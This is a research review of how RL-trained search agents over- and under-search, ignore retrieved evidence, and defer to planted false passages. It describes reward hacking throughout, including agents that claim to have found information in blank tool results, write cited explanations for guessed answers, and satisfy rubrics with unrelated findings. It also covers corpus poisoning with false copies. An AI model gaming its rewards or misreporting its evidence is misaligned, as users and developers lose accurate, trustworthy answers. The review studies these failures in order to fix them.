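Both measures are rough. The over-search test counts any search that leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model gives the same wrong answer with and without it. A search can also be worthwhile when the model remembers the right answer, because it may not have known that the answer was right. The under-search test counts every wrong conclusion as a missing search, even when the cause was a reasoning error that no passage would have prevented.

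On four multi-hop test sets, the 7B Search-R1 model could have skipped 27.7 percent of its searches, and R1-Searcher's model could have skipped 20.2 percent. Of the steps taken without searching, 34.0 percent were wrong for Search-R1 and 63 percent for R1-Searcher. On 51.2 percent of MuSiQue questions, Search-R1 made more searches than the annotated number of linked facts. It answered about 17 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 31 percent when the number of searches matched the number of facts, though harder questions could again explain the difference.

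The same group measured both problems at two model sizes in a later paper, *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This time they put each query to the model as a question on its own. These are the results for instruct models that they trained with a reward for the answer and the format:

| Algorithm | Size | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3B | 8.4 | 52.1 |
| GRPO | 7B | 5.2 | 43.3 |
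| PPO | 3B | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| PPO | 7B | 7.6 | 33.9 |

Under-search fell with model size under both PPO and GRPO. This could be because the larger model knows more, and so makes fewer mistakes when it relies on memory, even if it is no better at deciding when to search. Over-search fell with size under GRPO but rose under PPO.

The over-search rates here are far below the 27.7 percent in *Search Wisely*, and most of the difference seems to come from a change in the test. HiPRAG's abstract reports a drop from over 27 percent to 2.3 percent, but the comparable baseline under its own test was 5.2 percent. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the 7B Search-R1 model searched on 82.8 percent of the questions it could answer without searching, and that a HiPRAG model searched on all of them, which is hard to reconcile with an over-search rate of 2.3 percent. The rates are therefore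 useful mainly for comparing models within one study.

### Larger models in 2026

The cruder defects are rare in larger models. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models, including GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on BrowseComp-Plus. Near-identical consecutive queries made up 5.0 percent of gpt-oss-120b's moves and at most 1.5 percent of the other five models'. Malformed calls were almost absent except in Tongyi DeepResearch, at 11.3 percent, because its query format didn't match the test software. The six models differ in training as well as size, so the low rates can't be attributed to size alone.

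Between 77.5 and 93.6 percent of searches still turned up no new relevant document, counting any pages the model opened afterwards. Such fruitless searching differs from over-search, since a model facing a hard question can't know in advance which query will fail. But models tended to find the useful documents early. Rollouts with wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those with right answers, and most of the extra length came after the model had found its last useful document.

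All six models attempted the same 830 questions, so Liu and colleagues could compare them question by question. On 366 questions, some models retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others didn't. Models that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that didn't. Failure to find the evidence is therefore associated with wrong answers even when question difficulty is held fixed.

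Repeated queries mattered much less. A model that repeated itself one standard deviation more was 1.9 percentage points less likely to find such a document, and repetition was no longer associated with correct answers once the analysis accounted for what the model had retrieved. When the models disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average than the incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues interpret long searching mainly as a symptom of failure, which supports the doubt about the first DeSA comparison.

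More capable systems can also be more wasteful. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching in the aggregate, as continued searching that uses more resources while barely improving correctness. They measure resource use as a weighted token count, which adds the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search. They varied the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 search turns. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then stayed flat, while weighted token use per correct response kept climbing. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled this figure and lifted answer accuracy from 74.1 to 74.6 percent.

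Code tools show a similar pattern. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, classed school mathematics problems as easy or hard for each model by whether it could usually solve them without tools. The 32B version of ReTool averaged 3.09 tool calls per easy problem and 2.90 per hard one. Six commercial and other large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, called tools less often than ReTool, but almost as often on easy problems (0.53 calls on average) as on hard ones (0.58). Zeng and colleagues also found that these models' accuracy on easy problems fell by 6.8 points on average when they had the tool. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because the problems were classed as easy based on the models' success without tools, and some of those successes were lucky and would not be repeated.

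### Why the answer reward leaves these habits in place

An answer-only reward does not penalise wasted queries. A search that helps even slightly raises the average score, so training favours searching by default. In an answer-only run by Tang and colleagues, the share of rollouts without a search fell almost to zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about half. Zeng and colleagues report that the number of turns with a tool call rose by 65 percent during answer-only training.

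Under-search persists for a related reason, which is that a lucky guess from memory gets the same full reward as an answer the model looked up. When one guess in a group is right and the rest are wrong, GRPO strongly reinforces the right one, and the model becomes more likely to guess on similar questions. In the long run, training will favor searching only if it succeeds more often than guessing, which may not happen if the model is weak and words its queries badly.

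The same reward can therefore lead to constant searching in one model and almost none in another, depending on the habits each starts with. *R1-Searcher*'s Llama model stopped searching without a first stage that rewarded searching. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with image tools. A model trained on answer accuracy alone stayed near one tool call per question, while a model first trained with direct tool supervision made three to five throughout its second stage, which had no bonus for using tools. In DeSA, training from scratch with an exact-match reward left 23.4 percent of rollouts defective. The same reward halved the defects when the second stage applied it to a model that had already learned to search.

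Wasted queries do matter when a rollout runs into a limit. Search-R1 allows only four actions, so a duplicate query can use up one the model needed. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 38.0 percent of Tongyi DeepResearch's rollouts ended without an answer, mostly because retrieved text had filled the context window. The answer reward can discourage this kind of waste only when it keeps the model from answering correctly.

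### Rewarding confident queries

*Search Wisely* proposes a small change to the reward, called β-GRPO. It defines a rollout's confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in its search queries, which is a rough measure of the model's certainty. A rollout that includes a search scores 1 only if the answer is correct and the confidence is above a threshold β, set at 0.4. A correct answer without any search still scores 1.

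Wu and colleagues tested four 3B Search-R1 models on four multi-hop test sets. Responses with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. This is only a correlation, and an easy question could produce both a confident query and a correct answer.

Training on the new reward from scratch failed because the model didn't learn to search effectively. The reported runs instead started from a trained 3B Search-R1 model and continued for 200 steps. Average exact match reached 30.9 percent with the ordinary answer reward and 34.4 percent with β-GRPO. Over-search fell from 21.1 to 19.9 percent, and under-search fell from 42.0 to 34.7 percent.

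The accuracy gain is considerable for such a simple change, but the method barely reduces over-search. This makes sense, since the probability of a query's tokens reflects the model's confidence in the query's wording, and that confidence can be high even when the search is unnecessary. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave nearly the same accuracy, 34.1 and 33.6 percent.

### Charging for each call

A more direct remedy is to charge for every search. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of searches, the reward becomes

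$$R = C - \alpha N$$

With this penalty, a search raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $\alpha$. GRPO's comparison within groups distorts this trade-off. Suppose all five rollouts on a hard question fail, four after two searches each and one without searching. Under the answer reward alone, all five score the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the search penalty, the four score $-2\alpha$ each and the one that never searched scores 0, which gives it an advantage of +2. This advantage is the same for any positive $\alpha$, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The model therefore learns to stop searching on the questions it can't yet answer.

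This may be part of what went wrong when Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty. The model searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of answer-only training, and the run collapsed at around step 250. They call this reward hacking, which is accurate insofar as the model avoided the penalty by skipping searches it needed. But the reward was as much at fault, because it penalized useful and useless searches equally.

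Prompts that discourage tool use are also indiscriminate. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that they cut calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and that each avoided call lowered accuracy more on the hard ones.

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, sets the search penalty separately for each question. During training, the model attempts each question both with and without the search engine. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If none of those succeed but some attempts with search do, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. It applies no penalty in unclear cases. The penalty begins only after a first stage of ordinary answer training, and it applies only to fully correct answers, so the model doesn't learn the wrong lesson from failed groups. *LightSearcher* (2025) likewise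 restricts its penalty to questions that the model can answer from memory.

With a language model judging the answers, the 7B SAAS model averaged 48.7 percent accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1 scored 42.9 percent with 1.25 searches, and HiPRAG 49.8 percent with 2.19. When Tang and colleagues applied the search penalty to a 3B model from the start rather than later in training, its accuracy fell from 45.8 percent to 40.9. The 7B model still searched on 45.9 percent of the questions it could answer unaided.

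For tasks with several parts, *ASTRA* (2026) uses a reward that falls slightly with each extra tool call. If a task has $n$ sub-tasks and the model completes $k$ of them with $c$ calls, the reward is $2k/(n+c)$. When the reward counted only the share of sub-tasks completed, the model made more and more calls until training collapsed. The model largely stopped calling tools when the reward counted only completed sub-tasks per call. Training was stable with the combined reward. In mathematics, Zeng and colleagues used a reward that balanced correctness against efficiency. It cut tool calls by 66.7 percent in a 7B model and 60.7 percent in a 32B model with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that most of the calls had contributed nothing.

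Another option is to intervene while the model is searching. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) does this by inserting messages during training. If several searches in a row have added little, a message tells the model to stop searching. If recent results were useful but the model still gives the correct answer a low probability, a message tells it to search once more. Both messages are phased out before training ends. A 3B model trained without the messages scored three to four points lower on average.

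Reducing unnecessary searches does little for accuracy by itself. HiPRAG adds a bonus for the share of steps that are neither over-search nor under-search, and Wu and colleagues also tested a bonus for avoiding each problem separately. Their 3B baseline scored 59.3 percent cover match. A bonus for avoiding over-search alone gave 58.8 percent, and under-search rose from 47.5 to 52.7 percent as the model searched less readily. A bonus for avoiding under-search alone gave 63.3 percent, close to the 64.1 percent from targeting both.

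## Do their answers rest on what they found?

A model can search before answering and still not use what it finds. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that leads from a Roman conqueror to a naval battle and asks which legendary queen died in its aftermath. The model proposed Cleopatra before its first search, then included her name in a query, and the results contained it too. In another example, four clues point to a single year. The model searched for just one of them, the first regular colour broadcasts by an American television network, and took 1951 as its main candidate before checking the rest.

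In the successful Citibank rollout, by contrast, the model seems to have based its answer on evidence, since it found the year 1812 and then looked up that year's president. An answer reward gives all three rollouts a 1. The final answer doesn't show whether the model needed to retrieve anything or whether its answer relied on the results, and *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a grader would need both pieces of information to tell equally correct rollouts apart.

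GRPO favours rollouts that retrieved the evidence only to the extent that they score better than the other rollouts in their group. If the model already knows the answer, rollouts without the evidence score just as well. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) offers this as a reason why search agents can become more accurate without relying more on evidence. Skipped searches are easy to spot in a rollout, but it is harder to tell whether a model that searched used the results.

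### Calls that change nothing

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this behaviour tool-call hacking, which they define as earning a high reward with well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They apply the term only to retrieval tools. A program's output is often the answer itself or an error message, so a model can't easily ignore it without visible consequences. A retrieved passage, however, affects the answer only through the model's reading of it, which nobody can observe directly.

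Researchers can test whether a model relies on a tool's results by changing them and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In an extreme version, Ma and colleagues kept the structure of the tool's response but replaced its text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, a search agent trained on the open web with rewards for format and correct answers, still wrote in its reasoning that it had found the information and would now check the next point. A model trained with Ma and colleagues' own method wrote that the results held nothing relevant and that it would try another tool.

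This striking example is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. Ma and colleagues show one reasoning step from each model, with the details blanked out, and say that the contrast holds across queries but give no rate. DeepResearcher would also rarely have seen a response of one meaningless word in training.

They also count it as a sign of tool-call hacking when a model comes to use one tool almost exclusively. When they retrained DeepResearcher with an extra source of information, it sent 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser that reads whole pages. This shows that the model failed to learn what the other tools were for, but it may still have used what web search returned. For many questions, the short extracts in a list of search results may be enough.

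#### Making the model show its evidence

The remedy in *Proof-of-Use* gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each tool response the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the items it means to use. A rollout with invalid format scores −1. Any other rollout receives the average of three rewards:

- The citation reward is +1 for each step whose verdict and citations are valid and consistent with each other, and −1 for each other step, averaged over the steps.
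- The sensitivity reward tests whether the verdict depends on the text. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "helpful". The training program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability again. If it falls to 0.2, the reward is 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9, the reward is 0. When the verdict was "not helpful", the program inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise.
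- The answer reward at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the model improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

With a language model judging the answers, the resulting 7B model averaged 67.4 percent over the seven test sets. DeepResearcher averaged 60.2 percent with the same tools and 61.8 percent with its original two tools. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a set of biomedical questions, the new model's score also fell less, from 45.6 to 43.9 percent, compared with a drop from 38.9 to 31.8 percent for DeepResearcher.

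It is less clear how much of this comes from better use of evidence. Their model first imitated rollouts written by GPT-5. Imitation alone averaged only 41.9 percent, so the reinforcement learning mattered a great deal, but the comparison lacks a model trained on the answer alone after the same imitation. The sensitivity reward also tests the verdict rather than the answer, so a model could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. Because the invented passages need not be true, the reward teaches the model to accept text that merely looks relevant. This could be harmful when search results repeat a false claim, a problem that *EchoSpec* (2026) studies.

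#### Is it reward hacking?

One can apply the earlier test by asking how the score would change without the ignored calls. Ma and colleagues write the usual reward as a weighted sum of correct format and correct answer. A well-formed rollout that gave the same answer without any calls would get the same score, so the calls add nothing to the reward, and ignoring their results is a defect rather than a hack. Ma and colleagues say that existing training mainly rewards the act of calling tools, but their formula includes no reward for it.

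When a reward requires tool calls, as the one in *Rufus-Air* does, making pointless searches before giving a remembered answer becomes reward hacking, because the searches raise the score. A clearer case came from a small bonus the developers gave for putting a final answer in a box. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools, so they removed it.

Whether answering from memory is a hack depends on what the designers wanted. Ma and colleagues wanted answers based on evidence, so by their standard it is a hack, whether or not the model also makes tool calls that don't affect its answer.

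### Skipping most of the question

Questions for deep-research agents often chain ten or more clues, and a model may need only the last few. *Chaining the Evidence* includes a question that starts with a charity supporting three health organisations, passes through a hospital, a city, a bus station and a highway, and asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on answers alone started with the last clues. It found a parkway along the St. Lawrence River and correctly answered that the St. Lawrence Parks Commission had taken it over, which earned full marks. The city was Kingston, Ontario, but the model briefly considered Ottawa and St. Paul and moved on, without naming the hospital or the charity.

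The same habit led to a wrong answer on a harder question about two married spies, one of whom had helped a journalist research a novel. The question asked for the journalist's nationality. After 37 rounds the model had identified neither spy, and it chose the answer "American". It then wrote an explanation, with citations, that presented the American columnist David Ignatius as the journalist. The correct answer was Australian. If it had been American, an answer reward would have reinforced both the guess and the invented explanation.

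#### A checklist for each question

The researchers, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, responded with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). Before training starts, a language model splits each question into statements of a single fact, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to identify. A rubric is a list of such criteria. After each rollout, a judge model checks the agent's final response against it. A statement passes only if it meets three conditions:

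- The response names everything that the statement refers to.
- The web pages that the response cites support the statement.
- Other supported statements link it to the final answer.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass. The judge considers at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't gain by citing everything it has seen. Statements must also be linked to the answer. When the researchers removed this requirement, the agent learned to raise its rubric score by satisfying isolated statements with findings unrelated to its answer, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. The BrowseComp score of their 4B model fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent.

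Their training method, C-GRPO, combines the rubric with the answer reward. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the rollout's rubric score divided by the highest in its group, the reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha\, C S$$

The researchers set $\alpha = 0.3$, so a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores between 0.7 and 1. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct, and the best supports eight of ten statements while another supports four. These two score 1.00 and 0.85. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from this group, but C-GRPO makes the better-supported rollout more likely.

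Wrong answers get no rubric bonus because GRPO only compares rollouts within a group. Suppose six of eight rollouts run past the length limit and score 0, and the other two give wrong answers with well-cited explanations. If those two each earned a bonus of 0.3, they would each get an advantage of about +1.73, and training would make the wrong answers more likely. Groups like this are common early in training. When the researchers gave the bonus to all rollouts, the 4B model did worse on all four benchmarks than with the answer reward alone.

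#### What the rubric changed

The researchers trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens per rollout and tested at that limit and at twice the length. These are average accuracies over the four benchmarks:

| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens (%) | 4B, 128,000 tokens (%) | 30B, 64,000 tokens (%) | 30B, 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then answer reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
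| Then C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

The answer reward improved accuracy at the length limit used in training. With a longer limit, models trained with this reward were slightly less accurate than before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, and the training curves fit that explanation. Under both rewards, the agents first learned to make fewer tool calls to stay within the limit. Under the answer reward, the number of calls recovered slightly and then declined further, while under C-GRPO it rose again.

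Skipping clues is closer to reward hacking than the decorative calls are, because skipping can itself earn reward. A rollout that checks every clue risks exceeding the limit and scoring 0. But the limit can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because C-GRPO trained under the same limit.

The rubric's effect on the explanations was smaller. The BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved averaged 10.1 statements each. The agent met all three conditions for 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers alone and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Even with the rubric, about half of the statements, on average, remained unproven in the response. The counts also depend on what the agent wrote down, and the answer reward gave no credit for a full explanation.

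A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source matches the clue. On the spy question, the C-GRPO model correctly identified Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, a Soviet agent, and the Australian correspondent she had helped. According to one clue, her husband had revealed himself to a group of foreign officers, but in the model's source, an old acquaintance had recognised him. The model detected this difference but still cited the source.

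### Does the written reasoning follow from the evidence?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three links within a rollout: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a string rule checked whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. They applied these measures to published 7B models, including DeSA, which Wang and colleagues trained first to retrieve and then to answer.

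| Model | Test set | Exact match (%) | Query follows from reasoning (%) | Reasoning uses retrieved text (%) | Answer appears in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| ReSearch | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| DeSA | Natural Questions | 46.8 | 62.7 | 25.5 | 57.5 |
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
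| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | HotpotQA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly search for the information their reasoning has just called for, but they are weaker at using what they retrieve. On HotpotQA, more than two in five pieces of reasoning failed to take account of the text the model had just retrieved, even though the judge only had to check whether the reasoning considered it. Higher accuracy doesn't bring higher scores on these measures. DeSA is more accurate than ReSearch on both test sets but scores far lower on all three links.

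A model with a low score may still have used the evidence. Xu and colleagues examined a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for format. On Natural Questions, it scored 24.1 percent for using retrieved text and 3.2 percent for the link to the answer, yet its exact match was 48.8 percent. This model often went straight from the results to the next query without discussing them. In one rollout, it repeated that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered Wilhelm Röntgen. It may well have taken the name from a passage it had just read.

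The measures therefore show whether a reader could trace the answer through the written reasoning. They can also overstate a model's reliance on a passage, since the model may discuss it at length and still answer from memory. To find out whether the answer depends on the passage, one has to change the passage, as Ma and colleagues did.

Xu and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with a small bonus for reasoning that uses the retrieved text. Average exact match rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent, and the share of reasoning that used the text rose from 60.8 to 69.7 percent. The same small model that awarded the bonus in training also judged whether the reasoning used the text, so the gain in faithfulness is less certain than the gain in accuracy.

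They introduced the bonus only after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, the faithfulness score reached 76.6 percent but exact match was only 43.3. They say the model had learned to hack the faithfulness reward. It may have, but accuracy was no lower than with the answer reward alone, and these scores alone don't show that the reasoning merely looked faithful.

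### Questions that give the answer away

Whether a shortcut exists depends partly on the question. Deng and colleagues show why a long list of clues doesn't guarantee a long search. A set of clues $P$ identifies the answer if only one candidate satisfies all of them. Let $M(P)$ be the smallest number of searches that returns evidence for every clue in $P$, and let $d(P)$ be the length of the shortest possible chain of dependent searches, each needing a name or fact from the one before. A solver that relies only on retrieved evidence then needs at least this many searches:

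$$\min_{P}\; \max\{M(P),\, d(P)\}$$

The minimum is taken over every identifying set, including any the question's writer never noticed. If one clue is enough and a single search confirms it, the minimum is 1, however many other clues the question contains.

Deng and colleagues name four ways this happens. A single clue may be too distinctive, as with the television broadcast of 1951. One page may cover several clues, as when a search about a Samoan holding company returned an extract that named the firm and gave several of the facts in the question. The question may contain a phrase that works as a query. For example, one question quoted a trade union leader's remark that people "want to work, not protest", and the model pasted the words into a search that returned his name, Jack Munro. Finally, the model may have learned the answer in training, as with Cleopatra.

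#### Who names the answer first?

Deng and colleagues detect answers from memory with an automatic rule that flags a rollout if the model names the correct answer before any retrieved text contains it. Three annotators checked 200 rollouts without knowing how the rule had classified them. They confirmed the behaviour in 89 percent of the rollouts the rule flagged and found it in 3 percent of the others.

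They then had Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, attempt 200 questions from each of seven datasets for training search agents, including their own, FORT. All columns except accuracy cover only the questions the model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Model names the answer first (%) | Round in which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 2.1 | 5.7 | 20.6 | 97.5 |
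| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.6 | 5.9 | 30.6 | 99.0 |
| DeepDive | 7.4 | 15.5 | 47.7 | 94.0 |
| FORT | 10.7 | 46.9 | 141.0 | 60.5 |
| REDSearcher | 11.8 | 18.7 | 92.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepResearch-9K | 27.3 | 3.4 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| OpenSeeker | 31.9 | 9.3 | 84.7 | 67.5 |

A model that searches many times may still not rely on what it finds. Correct rollouts on OpenSeeker used about 85 calls, but the answer typically appeared by the ninth round, and in nearly a third of them the model had already named it from memory. That share varies by model, and was 20.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. InfoSeek's low rate probably doesn't make it a good test of evidence use, because its questions are so easy that the answer may turn up before the model guesses.

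Naming the answer early isn't always a fault. A person might guess at once that the answer is Cleopatra and then look for evidence that could prove the guess wrong. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that uses retrieval mainly to confirm a guess from reasoning in which the evidence changes what the model does next. Deng and colleagues' measure can't separate the two once the model has guessed correctly.

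DeepDive supplied the training questions for CaRR. DeepDive's rate of 7.4 percent suggests that memory explains few of the correct answers to those questions, at least for this model, and that shortcuts like the one on the St. Lawrence question come mostly from the clues.

#### Closing the shortcuts

FORT's developers design its questions to be harder to answer by shortcut. They start from obscure subjects, often ones without an English Wikipedia page, and take facts from different sources. They withhold intermediate names and blur exact values, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then attempts each draft question, and the system revises those it solves too easily or can't solve.

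Blurring a question may leave it with more than one right answer, and an answer reward gives 0 to any that isn't recorded. In an audit of 50 draft questions that the agent had at first failed to solve, 72 percent had a unique answer before revision and 90 percent did afterwards.

The controls make shortcuts rarer. When Deng and colleagues removed six of them one after another, the solver's accuracy rose from 64.2 to 92.0 percent, its retrieval calls fell from 92.3 to 30.7, and the share of answers it named first rose from 12.7 to 26.1 percent. Removing only the preference for obscure subjects raised that share to 15.3 percent.

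To test whether such questions also make better training material, they built four sets of 3,000 rollouts and trained the same model on each:

| Source of questions | Average retrieval calls | Model names the answer first (%) | BrowseComp after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open datasets | 30 | 8.7 | 55.7 |
| Six open datasets | 65 | 13.4 | 59.7 |
| Six open datasets | 100 | 16.1 | 60.7 |
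| FORT | 100 | 9.2 | 63.9 |

Longer searches helped, and FORT's questions added another 3.2 points at the same average search length. That gain comes from one evaluation run, and the questions differ in more than their shortcuts. The model also learned by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful rollouts, without reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't establish how much these questions would help training with an answer reward.

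Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, come closer to testing that. They study systems in which one model, the proposer, writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. In an earlier system, Dr. Zero, the proposer is rewarded for writing questions that are hard for the solver. Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero with two models and found that the proposer had written more than 80 percent of its supposed multi-hop questions without searching. For most questions, the answer was already in the proposer's starting passage. This can't be seen from the solver's success rate, since a question may be hard without requiring more than one passage.

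Their alternative gives the proposer chains of linked facts and rewards it for questions that need the whole chain. A frozen model computes $\ell$, the average log-probability of the words of the correct answer $A$ to question $q$, with different passages in front of it:

$$g = \ell(A \mid q, \text{all passages}) - \max_{b}\, \ell(A \mid q, b)$$

Here $b$ ranges over the shortcuts: no passage, the starting passage, the results of a single search, and each passage alone. The proposer earns this part of its reward only if $g$ is positive, meaning that the full evidence supports the answer better than any shortcut does. The solver still trains with GRPO on answer correctness. Across five starting models, its average exact match on multi-hop questions was 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than with Dr. Zero, so better questions can improve a solver's results without changing its answer reward.

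## What do they do when the evidence is missing or misleading?

On the open web, dozens of pages may repeat a false claim while the source that settles the question appears only once. Sometimes no page settles it. Yang, Zeng and Li created both situations in *EchoSpec* by editing the documents that the model searches.

They took 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and followed the Search-R1 set-up, with its collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question they identified the primary passage, which states the answer, and then prepared different versions of the collection:

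- **False copies:** one, three or eight short passages, each worded differently, state the same wrong answer without support. The primary passage stays in place.
- **True copies:** the same short passages give the right answer instead.
- **Duplicated evidence:** paraphrases of the primary passage join the original.
- **Rewritten evidence:** the primary passage now gives a different answer, which counts as correct.
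- **Deleted evidence:** the primary passage and related passages that reveal the answer are gone, so the model should abstain.

The true and false copies share their wording, so a model can't easily reject the false ones by style. A simple text classifier did only somewhat better than chance at telling them apart.

One question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. When the collection held eight false copies, Search-R1 searched for Flannery and got three passages giving the year as 1890. It answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

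### How much of the weakness comes from training?

Yang and colleagues measure deference, the share of a model's previously correct answers that switch to the false one. With eight false copies, five base models and seven released search agents each switched between 58 and 73 percent of their correct answers. Larger models did no better; a 32-billion-parameter model switched 63 percent and its 7-billion-parameter relative switched 61 percent.

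Most of this weakness was there before the search training. In the main comparison, Search-R1 deferred only four to five percentage points more often than its base model. That gap could be due to chance, since each rate covers only the questions the model had answered correctly, roughly 300 for Search-R1 and 200 for the base model. A second evaluation in the same paper found a wider gap at eight copies, 69.1 against 58.8 percent.

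Yang and colleagues also trained three models on exact match themselves:

| Model | One copy, before training (%) | One copy, after (%) | Eight copies, before (%) | Eight copies, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.7 | 42.7 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9 | 35.2 | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 33.8 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

With eight copies, training made both Qwen models more likely to defer and the Llama model slightly less likely to. With one copy, it made two of the three models less likely to defer. Part of the Qwen models' increase may reflect reduced caution, because training made them abstain much less and abstaining doesn't count as deferring.

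### The copies end the search

Eight true copies raised accuracy from 17–26 percent to 48–57 percent, while eight false copies lowered it to 5–9 percent. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the unedited collection and about 1.9 with eight copies of either kind, apparently because it stops once a passage states an answer. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning often stop too soon even without planted passages. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, such agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 percent of rollouts.

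Separating the rollouts that retrieved the primary passage from those that didn't shows where the copies do their damage. These figures again cover questions that each model had answered correctly on the unedited collection:

| 7B model | False copies | Retrieved the primary passage (%) | Deference if retrieved (%) | Deference if not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| Base | 8 | 20.1 | 30.8 | 69.7 |
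| Trained on exact match | 1 | 72.0 | 27.0 | 56.8 |
| Trained on exact match | 8 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 |

When the models retrieved the primary passage, eight copies swayed them about as much as one. The extra copies mattered mainly because they filled the top three results and the models stopped searching, so fewer rollouts reached the primary passage. About a third of the rollouts that retrieved it alongside eight copies still gave the false answer.

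The trained model found the primary passage more often than the base model did, but when it missed the passage, it was more likely than the base model to repeat the false claim.

Rollouts that reach the evidence may involve easier questions, so the table alone doesn't prove that more searching would help. Yang and colleagues tested this by forcing Search-R1 to make at least three searches. With eight copies in the collection, the share of rollouts that reached the primary passage rose from 14.0 to 29.5 percent, but deference fell only from 64.4 to 55.5 percent. They explain that the model used its extra searches to confirm the false answer. They also say it still sided with the copies after finding the primary passage, which fits poorly with their claim that models weigh evidence well once they have it.

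A question about who wrote a Brandi Carlile song shows the first habit. The false copies named Tim Hanseroth, so Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he wrote songs for Carlile, and gave his name. A search for the song itself would have found the right answer, Phil Hanseroth.

### When the answer isn't there

In the deleted-evidence test, the prompt told the model it could abstain. The untrained 7B model abstained on 47 percent of these questions. Yang and colleagues then trained it with an exact-match reward in three runs, and within 100 steps the rate had fallen to between 3 and 14 percent. When they removed the passages giving American football player Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname, a model trained this way made up a plausible one.

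However, every model tested, including the base model, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact. Much of what training removed was therefore a general tendency to abstain, which had also kept the base model from giving some correct answers.

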